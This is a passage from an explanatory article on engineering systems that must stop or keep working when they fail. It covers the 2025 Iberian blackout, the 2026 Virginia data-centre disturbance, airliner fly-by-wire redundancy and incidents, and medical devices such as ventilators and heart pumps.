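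The Navy approved procedures for emergency propulsion only after Thresher was lost. In what it calls a fast recovery start-up, the crew can restart the reactor immediately after a scram and draw limited amounts of steam for several minutes in the meantime. James Bryant, a retired captain who sued for the release of the inquiry's records, told the Associated Press that the Navy's technology had advanced faster than its procedures.

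James Collins, who served on the submarine USS George Washington before Thresher sank, recalls that his captain's standing orders were to keep the steam flowing after a scram in certain conditions, such as when the boat was deep. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, allowed this exception to his own procedures.

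## Two grid disturbances: Spain and Portugal in 2025, Virginia in 2026

On Thresher, the scram procedure protected the reactor but took away the propulsion the submarine needed. A power grid has the same conflict in thousands of places, because power stations, lines and large customers all have equipment that disconnects them to prevent damage. On 28 April 2025, generators disconnected one after another, causing a blackout across Spain and Portugal. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia disconnected together, but the grid kept operating.

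### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The grid's frequency shows whether it does. Alternating current goes through 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, in step with the heavy spinning generators in most power stations. When demand exceeds generation, the generators give up some of their rotational energy and slow down, so the frequency falls. It rises when generation exceeds demand.

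The speed of the fall depends on the grid's inertia, written *H*. This is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the generators' full rated power. Just after a loss of generation, the frequency falls at a rate of

*f*₀ × *s* / 2*H*

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency and *s* is the shortfall as a fraction of rated power. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, the report of a committee that investigated the 2025 blackout, gives Spain's inertia that day as 2.3 seconds. On an isolated grid with that inertia, a 10 per cent shortfall would lower the frequency by about 1.1 Hz in the first second.

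Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends mainly on reactive power, the back-and-forth flow of energy that some equipment takes in during one part of each cycle and returns in the next. This flow does no useful work overall, and engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar) to distinguish it from the megawatts that customers use. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when heavily loaded, so voltage tends to rise when demand is low.

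Voltage or frequency too far from normal can damage equipment. Protective relays therefore disconnect a device when a measurement stays outside a set limit for a set time. In August 2003, relays in the American Midwest wrongly treated heavily loaded lines as short-circuited and disconnected them. That overloaded other lines and contributed to a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

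### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

If the frequency falls far enough, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortfall worse. Automatic load shedding, a fail-soft design, is meant to stop the fall before that point by cutting off some customers.

In Spain, when the grid frequency falls to 49.5 and then 49.3 Hz, relays disconnect the pumps that move water uphill into storage reservoirs. Six further steps, from 49.0 down to 48.0 Hz, disconnect other customers. Generators must keep running indefinitely above 48.5 Hz and for 30 minutes between 47.5 and 48.5 Hz, which gives these disconnections time to work. The arrangement assumes that the grid is short of generation.

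### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate on the Spanish grid. The first episode lasted nearly five minutes, and others followed. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, reduced exports to France and connected extra lines, following procedures agreed with its French counterpart. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power.

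The oscillations had earlier pulled the voltage down, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They then had to reconnect the reactors by hand. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

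Power stations also did less to hold down the voltage than they could have. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a solar plant that cut its output also absorbed less. Conventional stations were required to respond to the voltage, but several absorbed less than the rules demanded. Red Eléctrica asked for another gas-fired station, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

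| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:18 | A plant on the 400 kV network disconnects at 443.8 kV, and a mass disconnection begins |
| 12:33:19.6 | Imports from France peak at 3,807 MW, and the peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
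| 12:33:20.2 | Frequency reaches 49.5 Hz, and relays start cutting off pumps |
| 12:33:20.6 | Frequency reaches 49.0 Hz, the first step for other customers |
| 12:33:21.5 | The last alternating-current line to France disconnects |
| 12:33:22.0 | Frequency reaches 48.0 Hz, the last step |
| 12:33:30 | The Spanish mainland grid has no voltage |

The megawatt figures come from ENTSO-E. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) counts 834 MW in the third group instead of 928, but estimates from the fall in frequency that the true loss was about 1,150 MW.

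The Granada disconnection shows how the loss of some plants made further losses more likely. The plants there were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at the grid substation rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV, partly because nothing replaced that absorption. The lines running north also carried less power, so they absorbed less reactive power. The higher voltage brought other plants closer to their limits, and each one that disconnected raised it further. Near the end, a line disconnected at 485 kV, more than 20 per cent above its nominal voltage.

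Small solar installations, including those on houses, disconnected too. Their owners then drew power from the local network instead of supplying it. ENTSO-E found that this reduced the load on some transmission lines and raised the voltage further.

### Settings that disconnected plants too early

Spanish rules required a generator on the 400 kV network to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, and up to 480 kV briefly. Red Eléctrica stresses that these were minimums, and that no rule required a plant to disconnect on reaching them. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings violated the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections did not comply. Some relays acted instantly, based on voltage measured away from the plant's grid connection.

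The measurement point matters because a transformer separates the plant's network from the grid, and its voltage ratio changes only in steps. Red Eléctrica infers that some transformers were still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. When the grid's voltage rose quickly, the voltage on the plant's side could have gone too high while the voltage on the grid's side stayed within limits. In that case, the relay would have protected the plant from a real overvoltage, even though the plant was supposed to stay connected.

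The evidence for individual plants is less clear. Red Eléctrica says the voltage was within limits before both disconnections in Badajoz. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Modern Power Systems' account of the expert panel's interim findings, gives a reading of 435.4 kV for one of the disconnections, but the loss of the plant may have affected that reading. At the time, the panel did not know why either plant had disconnected.

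Spain's grid could run normally at up to 435 kV, only 5 kV below the 440 kV that plants had to tolerate for an hour. Portugal's normal limit was 420 kV. Red Eléctrica says relays typically need a margin of more than 2 per cent because voltage measurements are imprecise. On 440 kV that is about 9 kV, so a relay should not act below roughly 449 kV.

For the grid, a disconnection inside the required range is a spurious trip. Unlike a false trip on the refinery vessel, it can make the next trip more likely, and the refinery formulas have no term for that effect.

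### Why load shedding could not stop it

The relays on the transmission grid shed load at the right frequencies. They cut off at least about 2,000 MW of pumps and, by the third step, about 1,400 MW of large customers. ENTSO-E concludes that this could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was overvoltage. Most of the plants disconnected because of the voltage, before the frequency fell to the 47.5 Hz they were required to withstand. Even if load shedding had restored the frequency, the overvoltage would have kept disconnecting plants.

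The Spanish government's committee thinks load shedding probably made the overvoltage worse by removing load from lines that were already lightly loaded. Red Eléctrica agrees that shedding raised the voltage and says it spread the problem to the northern half of the country. Shedding could have hastened the collapse but did not start it, because the first customers lost power more than two seconds after the mass disconnection began. Load shedding applied one automatic response to conditions that needed different ones, as did the valve rule on Fukushima's isolation condenser.

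*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects some commentators' explanation that the grid had too little inertia because solar panels have no spinning mass. It quotes the expert panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe. More inertia slows a fall in frequency, but it does not absorb reactive power.

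The same reasoning applies to a direct-current cable that kept exporting 1,000 MW to France throughout the collapse. Operators had set it to constant power to damp the oscillations. The committee estimates that another setting could have improved Spain's supply by up to 3,000 MW, but doubts that this would have prevented the blackout. Stopping the cascade required equipment that could absorb reactive power faster than the disconnections raised the voltage. ENTSO-E recommends updating emergency plans to address fast voltage changes.

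Disconnecting the lines to France and Morocco did help, because it kept the collapse from spreading to those grids, which could then supply power for the restart. A gas-fired station needs electricity for its own equipment before it can generate any, so operators started with power from the two neighbours and from hydroelectric stations that can start unaided. They had restored about half of Spain's demand by 22:30 and nearly all of it by 07:00 the next day. A grid with no voltage can't electrocute anyone or burn out a transformer, but it leaves hospitals and water pumps dependent on their own backup supplies.

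### The dispute over responsibility

The government committee criticised how Red Eléctrica had scheduled power stations. After a station in the south became unavailable the evening before, the company scheduled a replacement only until 09:00. Industrial News' account of the findings, *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* (2025), notes that the number of conventional stations running was the lowest of the year so far. The committee also faulted stations that had failed to control voltage or had apparently disconnected improperly.

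Red Eléctrica denies that it scheduled too few stations. In its press statement *The SO presents its report* (2025), the company says it assumed in its calculations, as on any other day, that every station would follow the rules. It blames stations that did not absorb enough reactive power and plants that disconnected while the voltage was within limits. The association of large electricity companies blames Red Eléctrica for failing to correct a known weakness in voltage control, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

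Both sides have a point. The stations had a duty to control voltage, but the schedule left little margin for any station that failed to do so. In Red Eléctrica's defence, UKERC notes that the company had already proposed requiring renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause and did not assign liability. By December 2026, Spain's regulator had calculated the first penalties, which were for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The regulator had opened only three cases in the most serious category, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company and one against the generator Iberdrola.

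### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The Virginia disturbance began at 07:56, when a conductor on a 230 kV line belonging to the utility Dominion pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Relays isolated the short circuit within two or three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second. Circuit breakers then automatically reconnected the line in case the fault had cleared by itself, as faults often do after lightning, and disconnected it again each time the fault was still there. The presentation *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), prepared for the regional grid operator PJM, includes Dominion's preliminary findings and says the relays and breakers operated correctly.

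A short circuit lowers the voltage nearby until relays isolate the fault. Data centres in northern Virginia responded to the dip by switching to their own backup power, and the first wave, at 07:56:33, took 2,970 MW off the grid. With less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, as it had in Spain. A second wave of 1,099 MW followed at 07:57:40. PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage. However, breakers had also tried to reconnect the faulty line about ten seconds before it, so another voltage dip may have contributed.

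Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Generation then exceeded demand, so the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz.

Each site's protection worked for that site, because it moved the site from a disturbed supply to a working one, although Dominion found that one data centre had fed current back into the fault. For the servers, switching to backup power is fail-operational design. But like robotaxis that all stop at once, the data centres responded to the same disturbance in the same way, and the grid suddenly lost load equal to the output of several large power stations.

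PJM reports that the disturbance had no significant effect on reliability, despite large swings in voltage and frequency. Generators near the data centres absorbed reactive power, in one example 266 Mvar. Capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, disconnected automatically, and reactors came into use within about three minutes of the fault. PJM also cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that the rules allow. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

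It also helped that the loss in Virginia was less than 4 per cent of PJM's demand, while the first three groups of disconnections in Spain came to about 8 per cent of Spanish demand. But these losses have grown, as similar events in Virginia in July 2024 and February 2025 involved only about 1,500 MW each. A data centre's owner has little reason to notice this growth, since owners see only their own sites switch successfully to backup.

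### A duty to keep operating

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". The usual remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires equipment to stay connected and keep working through a short disturbance. This limits the owner's freedom to do what is safest for the site alone. Wind and solar plants once had the same problem, because their electronics disconnected them during minor disturbances. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

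American data centres have no national equivalent yet. On 4 May 2026, NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). This Level 3 alert, which sets out actions that NERC considers essential, covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that such loads can drop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

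The alert went to the companies that plan, own and operate the grid, not to the data centres. It lists seven actions, including collecting each site's protection settings, studying how the site would respond to a fault, and working with its owner to improve ride-through. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by 31 December 2026. These will cover the conditions for connecting a site and the data its owner must provide, but not a minimum level of ride-through. PJM expects a ride-through requirement in 2027. NERC also has to bring data centres under its authority. The draft rules it presented in August would register sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, up from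 the 20 MW and 60 kV under discussion in May.

In November 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, drafted its own ride-through requirements for large electronic loads. PJM is considering what to require, and Wharton's presentation cites ERCOT's requirements.

### When staying connected does damage

Owners reply, correctly, that staying connected can damage their equipment. Excess voltage can break down insulation. Low voltage can overheat power supplies, because a device that draws constant power needs 25% more current when the voltage falls by 20%. In Spain, one power station stayed connected until almost the end and absorbed reactive power to hold the voltage down. Its operator says this overheated the condenser that turns its steam back into water.

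Ride-through rules settle the conflict with a curve of voltage against time. Equipment must withstand a small deviation for a long time and a large one only briefly. Beyond the curve, the owner may disconnect it. Spain's rules for high voltage on the 400 kV network work like this:

| Voltage at the connection to the grid | What a generator must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 435 kV | Keep running normally |
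| Up to 440 kV | Stay connected for at least 60 minutes |
| Up to 480 kV | Stay connected briefly |
| Above 480 kV | No duty to stay connected |

The manufacturer can draw a second curve for what the equipment can survive. If that curve lies outside the grid's, engineers can set the relay between the two, so that it does not trip during disturbances the grid needs the site to withstand but does trip before damage occurs. If the curves cross, someone has to either pay for sturdier equipment or plan the grid to survive losing the site. NERC's alert requests better ride-through only "up to equipment capability limitations", which leaves much of the cost of planning for that loss with the grid.

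Unlike most generators, a data centre has batteries that can power its servers through a dip while the site stays ready to draw from the grid again. The grid then needs that demand to return promptly and predictably, so a draft NERC paper of July 2026 proposes minimum requirements for recovery as well as for ride-through.

Curves also need to allow for repeated dips. The Virginia data centres faced several dips in about 80 seconds as the breakers kept reconnecting the line, and equipment that can survive one dip may have drained its batteries or overheated by the fourth. A rule should therefore specify how many dips a site must withstand, and how close together.

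Spain already had a ride-through curve in 2025, but plants disconnected under conditions in which the curve required them to stay connected. In its alert, NERC asks grid companies to test new data centres with their computers running and, where possible, with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal. It also asks for recorders that capture how each site behaves in a real disturbance, which would show whether the site's relays follow the curve.

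## Aircraft flight controls: how a computer is built to keep working after it fails

A ride-through curve lets a data centre disconnect once a disturbance is severe enough, but an airliner needs its flight controls until it has landed. Engineers still build each flight-control computer to switch itself off when it goes wrong, with others ready to take over.

Older airliners use rods, cables and pulleys to connect the pilots' controls to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. The elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons and spoilers on the wings roll the aircraft.

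A flight control computer can fail by no longer sending commands or by sending wrong ones. On the Airbus A310 of the early 1980s, digital computers controlled only the slats and flaps that add lift at low speed, and the spoilers. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) reports that losing those functions only gave the crew more work, but that a surface moving by itself could be disastrous. Fail-safe computers were therefore enough. The A320, which entered service in 1988, controls all its surfaces electrically, so its system must avoid wrong commands and also keep working.

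### One in a billion

Aviation rules require any catastrophic combination of failures to be "extremely improbable". According to Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, this is usually taken to mean a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Under a separate rule for flight controls, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The same applies to a single failure combined with a hidden one, unless very strict maintenance covers the hidden failure.

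The second rule is valuable because nobody can confirm the first from flight experience. When Traverse and colleagues wrote, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if there had been no catastrophic control failures in that time, the true rate could still have been up to about 75 times the target, at 95 per cent confidence.

Calculations can also mislead. Suppose an aircraft has three control channels that all work at take-off, and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. Each channel then has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in any given hour, and if failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹².

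| Design | Chance per hour of losing every channel | Compared with the target of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 times too high |
| Three channels, independent failures | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 times better |
| Three channels, 1% of failures shared by all | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times too high |
| Three channels, 0.001% of failures shared by all | 10⁻⁹ | Just meets it |

If 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the result is a million times worse. To meet the target, no more than one failure in 100,000 could have a shared cause, and no test programme could measure so small a share. Designers instead look for shared causes and remove them one at a time.

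The figure of 10⁻¹² is also correct only if the aircraft can fly on its last channel. A plain two-out-of-three vote needs two working channels, and the chance of losing two in the same hour is 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times the target. The last channel must therefore detect its own faults without comparing itself with the others. Boeing and Airbus both build computers that can do this, but in different ways.

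### Boeing 777: three computers with three lanes each

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers. Each contains three lanes, and each lane is a complete small computer with its own processor and power supply.

Sensors on the pilots' controls send signals to four units called actuator control electronics, which digitize the signals and pass them to the flight computers over three data buses. All three lanes in each flight computer calculate the surface commands. One lane is in command and the other two check its results.

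The three flight computers then exchange their proposed commands and select the middle value. If the commands are 2.0, 2.1 and 15 degrees of elevator, they select 2.1. A single wrong value, however extreme, cannot move the result outside the range of the other two. The actuator control electronics turn the selected command into a signal that moves the surface.

Middle-value selection limits the effect of a fault immediately, but the computer must still remove the faulty lane. It disconnects a lane whose results differ from those of the other two by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. If that lane was in command, another takes over. The two remaining lanes can still detect an error by comparing results, but if they disagree, neither has a majority to confirm its result. The whole computer then disconnects, and the other two computers continue without it. If all three computers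 are lost, the actuator control electronics can still pass the pilots' inputs to the control surfaces in a simpler form.

The lanes use processors from AMD, Motorola and Intel, and Boeing's supplier used a different compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) for each. A flaw in one processor or compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each computer. A mistake in the specification would still be present in all nine lanes.

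### Airbus A320: computers that check themselves and switch off

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). All five are active at once, each with its own share of the work. The aircraft performs normally if one fails, and pilots can still fly it safely with only one working.

Each computer has two halves, a command channel and a monitoring channel, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and software. The command channel controls the surface. The monitoring channel makes its own calculation and compares the surface's actual position with the position it should have.

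If the difference exceeds a threshold and lasts long enough, relays cut the computer's outside connections. A standby computer that is already running takes over almost instantly. If it has to use another actuator, the old one switches to a damping mode that stops the surface from fluttering.

Setting the threshold involves the same conflict as setting a refinery trip. Briere and colleagues want it wide enough to avoid unwanted disconnections, because sensors are imprecise and the two channels are not perfectly synchronized. It also has to be tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error too small or too brief to detect. Engineers assess how those errors would affect the aircraft's handling and structure.

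A monitoring channel can also fail without any sign, leaving its partner unchecked. The computers therefore test themselves when the aircraft powers up, typically at least once a day.

On the later A340-600, one primary computer normally controls pitch. If it fails, a second primary takes over, and if that fails too, either of two secondary computers can do so. Traverse and colleagues say that three computers would meet the safety objectives. Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one already out of service.

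The flight controls of the 777 and the A320, like the steer-by-wire car with its two motors, are fail-operational systems made of parts that stop when they fail. A faulty computer has to disconnect before another can take over, because its wrong commands would work against its replacement.

### Different hardware, software and wiring

Two computers of the same design may switch off together, as both guidance units did on Ariane 501. Airbus therefore had different teams design the ELACs, which use Motorola 68010 processors, and the SECs, which use Intel 80186 processors. The command and monitoring channels of each type also have separate software, so the A320 has four software packages, although Briere and colleagues note that one would be enough to do the same work. The SECs also run simpler control laws, so there is less in them that can go wrong.

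The A320's computers are also physically separated in three places, and the wires to the actuators take different routes under the floor, overhead and through the cargo compartment. Three hydraulic systems power the actuators, and any one is enough to control the aircraft. If all the engines stop, a small turbine drops into the airflow and pressurises one of the hydraulic systems.

These precautions have helped on at least one flight. Briere and colleagues say that flight-control computers must keep working if their ventilation fails. But Traverse and colleagues describe an A320 flight on which the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature disabled both ELACs. They trace the loss to a component in one batch of the computers. The SECs, which had a different design, kept working.

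Such differences are becoming harder to maintain. There are now fewer electronics suppliers, so two teams that choose parts independently may pick the same ones. Airbus therefore now has the teams agree in advance to choose different components.

Finally, the A320 has a mechanical back-up that moves the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Airbus (2004) does not count this last resort in its certification case, so the electrical system has to meet the safety target without it. On the A380, an electrical back-up replaces the mechanical one.

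### Normal, alternate and direct law

A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's input into surface movements. In the A320's normal law, the pilot pulls the sidestick to request a load factor, the force that presses people into their seats, and the computers move the elevators to produce it. They also stop the pilot from flying outside a safe range. Briere and colleagues show limits of 2.5 g upwards and 1 g downwards, 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down, and 65 degrees of bank. Other limits protect against flying too fast and against stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift.

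These protections need reliable measurements of speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Three air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs) supply them, and the control laws generally need at least two independent sources that agree. When too many sources fail, the computers switch to a control law that needs less information.

| Law | What the pilot still has | What is gone |
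|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full control with every protection | Nothing |
| Alternate | Load-factor control in pitch and the limit on g | The limits on pitch attitude and bank, and firm protection against stalling and overspeed |
| Direct | Surfaces that move in proportion to the sidestick, and warnings of a stall or overspeed | All automatic limits and automatic trim |
| Mechanical back-up | The stabiliser, through the trim wheel, and the rudder, through the pedals | The sidesticks |

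In alternate law, the aircraft may nudge the nose away from a stall or excessive speed, but the pilot can override it. In direct law, the pilot also has to trim by hand, adjusting the stabiliser so the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the stick.

This is fail-soft design, and it first drops the functions that need the most data. A protection that relies on wrong data can be worse than none, because it can push the nose down when the aircraft is flying safely. But on the A320, lowering the landing gear in alternate law switches pitch control to direct law, so a crew with this failure has to land with less automatic help than it had in the cruise.

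### Landing in fog

Automatic landing leaves a pilot very little time to take over. An airliner on a normal approach at 140 knots descends about 12 feet a second, so at 100 feet it is around eight seconds from the ground.

Aviation authorities divide low-visibility approaches into categories. In a basic Category I approach, the pilots must see the runway or its lights by a decision height of at least 200 feet, or abandon the landing and climb away. Category II lowers the minimum decision height to 100 feet. Category III allows a lower decision height or none at all, depending largely on what happens when the automatic landing system fails.

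When a fail-passive system disconnects after a fault, the pilot has to climb away or, if the runway is in sight, finish the landing by hand. A fail-passive landing therefore has a decision height, typically 50 feet.

The A320's fail-operational system has two engaged autopilots, and either can finish the landing. Such a system has an alert height, commonly 100 feet on Airbus aircraft and 200 feet on many Boeings. If the aircraft loses some redundancy above that height, the crew climbs away or changes to an approach with a higher minimum. If the fault occurs below it, the landing continues.

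Continuing the landing on the one remaining autopilot exposes the aircraft to a second fault for seconds, while climbing away would expose it for minutes. If that autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it will fail in the next ten seconds is about one in 3.6 million. Climbing away would keep the aircraft flying close to the ground in fog, with the same fault, and then require another approach.

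### The A320 pitch-down of 30 October 2025

JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

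BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that this probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report, which records a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and names that computer as the cause. The system may have detected the fault and switched computers as intended, but too late or too roughly to protect people in the cabin. Investigators have not published a sequence of events that would confirm this.

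On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. The vulnerable software was L104, a version used in the ELAC. Regulators acted the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which restates the European agency's emergency order, states that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace L104 on affected aircraft before the next flight, in most cases by returning to the previous version, L103+. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

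About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the modification (Airbus, 2025). The American regulator's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026) estimates that the work takes three hours per aircraft and that about 550 American aircraft may need it. The order could be so abrupt because a parked airliner, unlike one in flight, is in a safe state.

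The solar explanation is doubtful. Ryden and Dyer (2025), radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, point out in *Expert comment* that radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, considers a cosmic ray from elsewhere in space more likely. It also reports that Airbus identified radiation as the cause by elimination, after testing other scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. That is weaker evidence than a record of the flipped bit.

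The software's weakness would be more worrying if normal radiation could trigger it, because aircraft are exposed to that on every flight. On 11 November, while the affected version was still in service, a solar storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitudes to almost ten times its usual level.

Designers expect bits to flip, and the standard defence is to have another channel make the same calculation. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes a second defence from his work on the A380's landing gear. The software kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check, without enough protection of this kind. That would explain how one flipped bit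 could get past a design meant to contain such faults.

Later documents have added little about the cause. The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and its record describes the ELAC software's design only as a possible contributing factor. The investigation is still open. EASA's new directive, issued on 8 July 2026, is similarly cautious and does not mention radiation. It still bans L104 but allows newer approved versions as well as L103+.

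### Qantas 72: bad data that passed the checks

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) was sending brief, false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight-control software was designed to filter out such spikes by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds after a reading jumped. SIDC explains that two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got through the filter. The computers then put the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

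In this case the stall protection caused the danger. Comparing the two halves of a computer does little good if both halves accept the same false reading, so the checks on incoming data need as much scrutiny as the computers. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

### Does redundancy make matters worse?

Redundancy adds complexity and causes more minor faults, as critics of such systems argue. If each of five computers fails once in 10,000 hours, one of them fails every 2,000 hours on average, so crews and mechanics deal with more failures than on an aircraft with one computer. Switchover logic and data filters can also have faults, as Qantas 72 showed. But a single computer that failed every 10,000 hours would be far too unreliable to fly an airliner. The criticism applies better to features that do not help to meet the safety target, and to software changes that have not had the same scrutiny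 as the original design.

The handover to pilots is harder to defend, because computers usually give up control when the data are confusing, which is also when a person has most trouble understanding the situation. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying over the Atlantic at night. The probes were all of the same type, so redundancy did not help. The autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to alternate law, which has no firm protection against a stall.

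Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept the angle-of-attack data, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall.

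There was good reason for the computers to reject the airspeed readings, since normal law acting on false data could have led to a repeat of the Qantas 72 upset. But handing over control is safe only if the person taking over can do the job, and the Air France crew had little training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Regulators have since required airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and other upsets. Airbus has also developed a back-up display that uses the angle of attack to show pilots a safe speed range when the airspeed readings fail.

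## Heart pumps and pacemakers: medical devices whose stopping can kill

Nurses, doctors and patients also have to take over when machines fail, sometimes with less time than the crew of Air France 447 had. Designers of medical devices therefore need to know which functions a patient can do without, and for how long.

### Essential performance and single faults

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, defines essential performance as a clinical function that would create an unacceptable risk if it were lost or degraded beyond the manufacturer's limits. The standard separately requires basic safety, which covers physical hazards such as shocks and burns. A device without power rarely causes a shock, but it may have lost its essential performance.

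The standard also requires equipment to stay safe under any single fault. Designers can use a part that is very unlikely to fail, such as reinforced insulation, or two protective measures, as long as the loss of one is detected before the other fails. If one fault inevitably causes another, the two count as one fault, so a backup that fails with the main part does not help. Implanted parts have their own standards, but their designers face the same problem.

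A radiotherapy machine should stop when it develops a fault and stay stopped, because the patient can have the rest of the dose another day. The 1980s Therac-25 often paused for minor faults, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. In Texas in 1986, an operator pressed the key after a pause, not knowing that the machine had just delivered a massive overdose, and the patient received another.

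A ventilator should keep running, because a patient who can't breathe may suffer brain damage within minutes. It has a battery in case the mains supply fails, and staff keep a resuscitation bag nearby, which they can squeeze to push air into the lungs. The standard for intensive-care ventilators accepts as essential performance either breaths within the set limits or an alarm when the machine cannot deliver them. Accepting an alarm is reasonable in a ward where a nurse can reach the bag in seconds.

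Whether an infusion pump can safely stop depends on the drug it delivers. The pump pushes fluid into a vein and stops if it detects air in the tube, because a large bubble can block blood flow. A ten-minute interruption is harmless if the fluid is salt water for mild dehydration. But noradrenaline, which holds up the blood pressure of patients in shock, has a half-life in the blood of roughly two and a half minutes, so only about 6 per cent is left after ten minutes. Nurses often prepare a second pump before the first runs out. Setting the pump to stop only for larger bubbles reduces false stops but lets more air through.

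### The HVAD and why it may not restart

Medtronic's HeartWare Ventricular Assist Device (HVAD) is a pump for people with severe heart failure. Surgeons attach it to the left ventricle, the chamber that supplies the body, and it drives blood into the aorta, the main artery. A cable called the driveline runs from the pump through the skin to a controller that the patient carries. The controller has two power sources.

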